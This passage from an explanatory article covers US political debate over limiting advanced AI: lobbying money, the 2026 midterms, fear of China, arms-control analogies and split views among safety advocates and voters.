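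Sanders blames technology companies' money. In his December speech he told Congress to stand up to their "hundreds of millions of dollars" in campaign contributions and lobbying. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, raised about $125 million in 2025 from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its later campaign against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law, could easily serve as a warning to other politicians.

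But the money's effect on the outcome is hard to show. Groups that favoured faster AI development struggled to win races in the 2026 midterms, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. The industry also disagrees about what to ask for. By September, Amodei, Altman and Musk were all calling for more government oversight, while Trump resisted it. Earlier in the year, nearly every major technology company except Anthropic signed a letter asking the administration to protect open-source AI. The request had nothing to do with superintelligence, but granting it could make AI harder to control, because nobody can recall every copy of a model once a company has published it for download.

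Fear of China has a clearer influence, because the people who can block legislation say it shapes their decisions. Trump has called AI a race the US must win and would accept guardrails only if they didn't let China pull far ahead. Casar says some in the technology industry object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. The public shares some of this worry, since most Americans think it is important for their country to have the most advanced AI. Amodei says the US lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, which would leave little time for a long pause by the US alone.

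Sanders answers by pointing to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, which shows that rivals can agree on limits even when they distrust each other. But under that treaty the two countries could count each other's missiles, and nobody has yet agreed how to inspect AI training. The fear of China is therefore a better argument against an American halt without a treaty than against trying to negotiate a treaty.

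People who want more safety also disagree about the remedy. Sanders wants a permanent ban, Hawley wants tests, Amodei wants a speed limit, and the AI Futures Project wants an international slowdown. Voters are divided too. When the AI Policy Institute offered them a choice between mandatory standards and a ban on more powerful AI, 66% preferred the standards. A legislator can therefore vote against every bill that would stop a company from building superhuman AI, support some tests instead, and truthfully claim to agree with most of the public.
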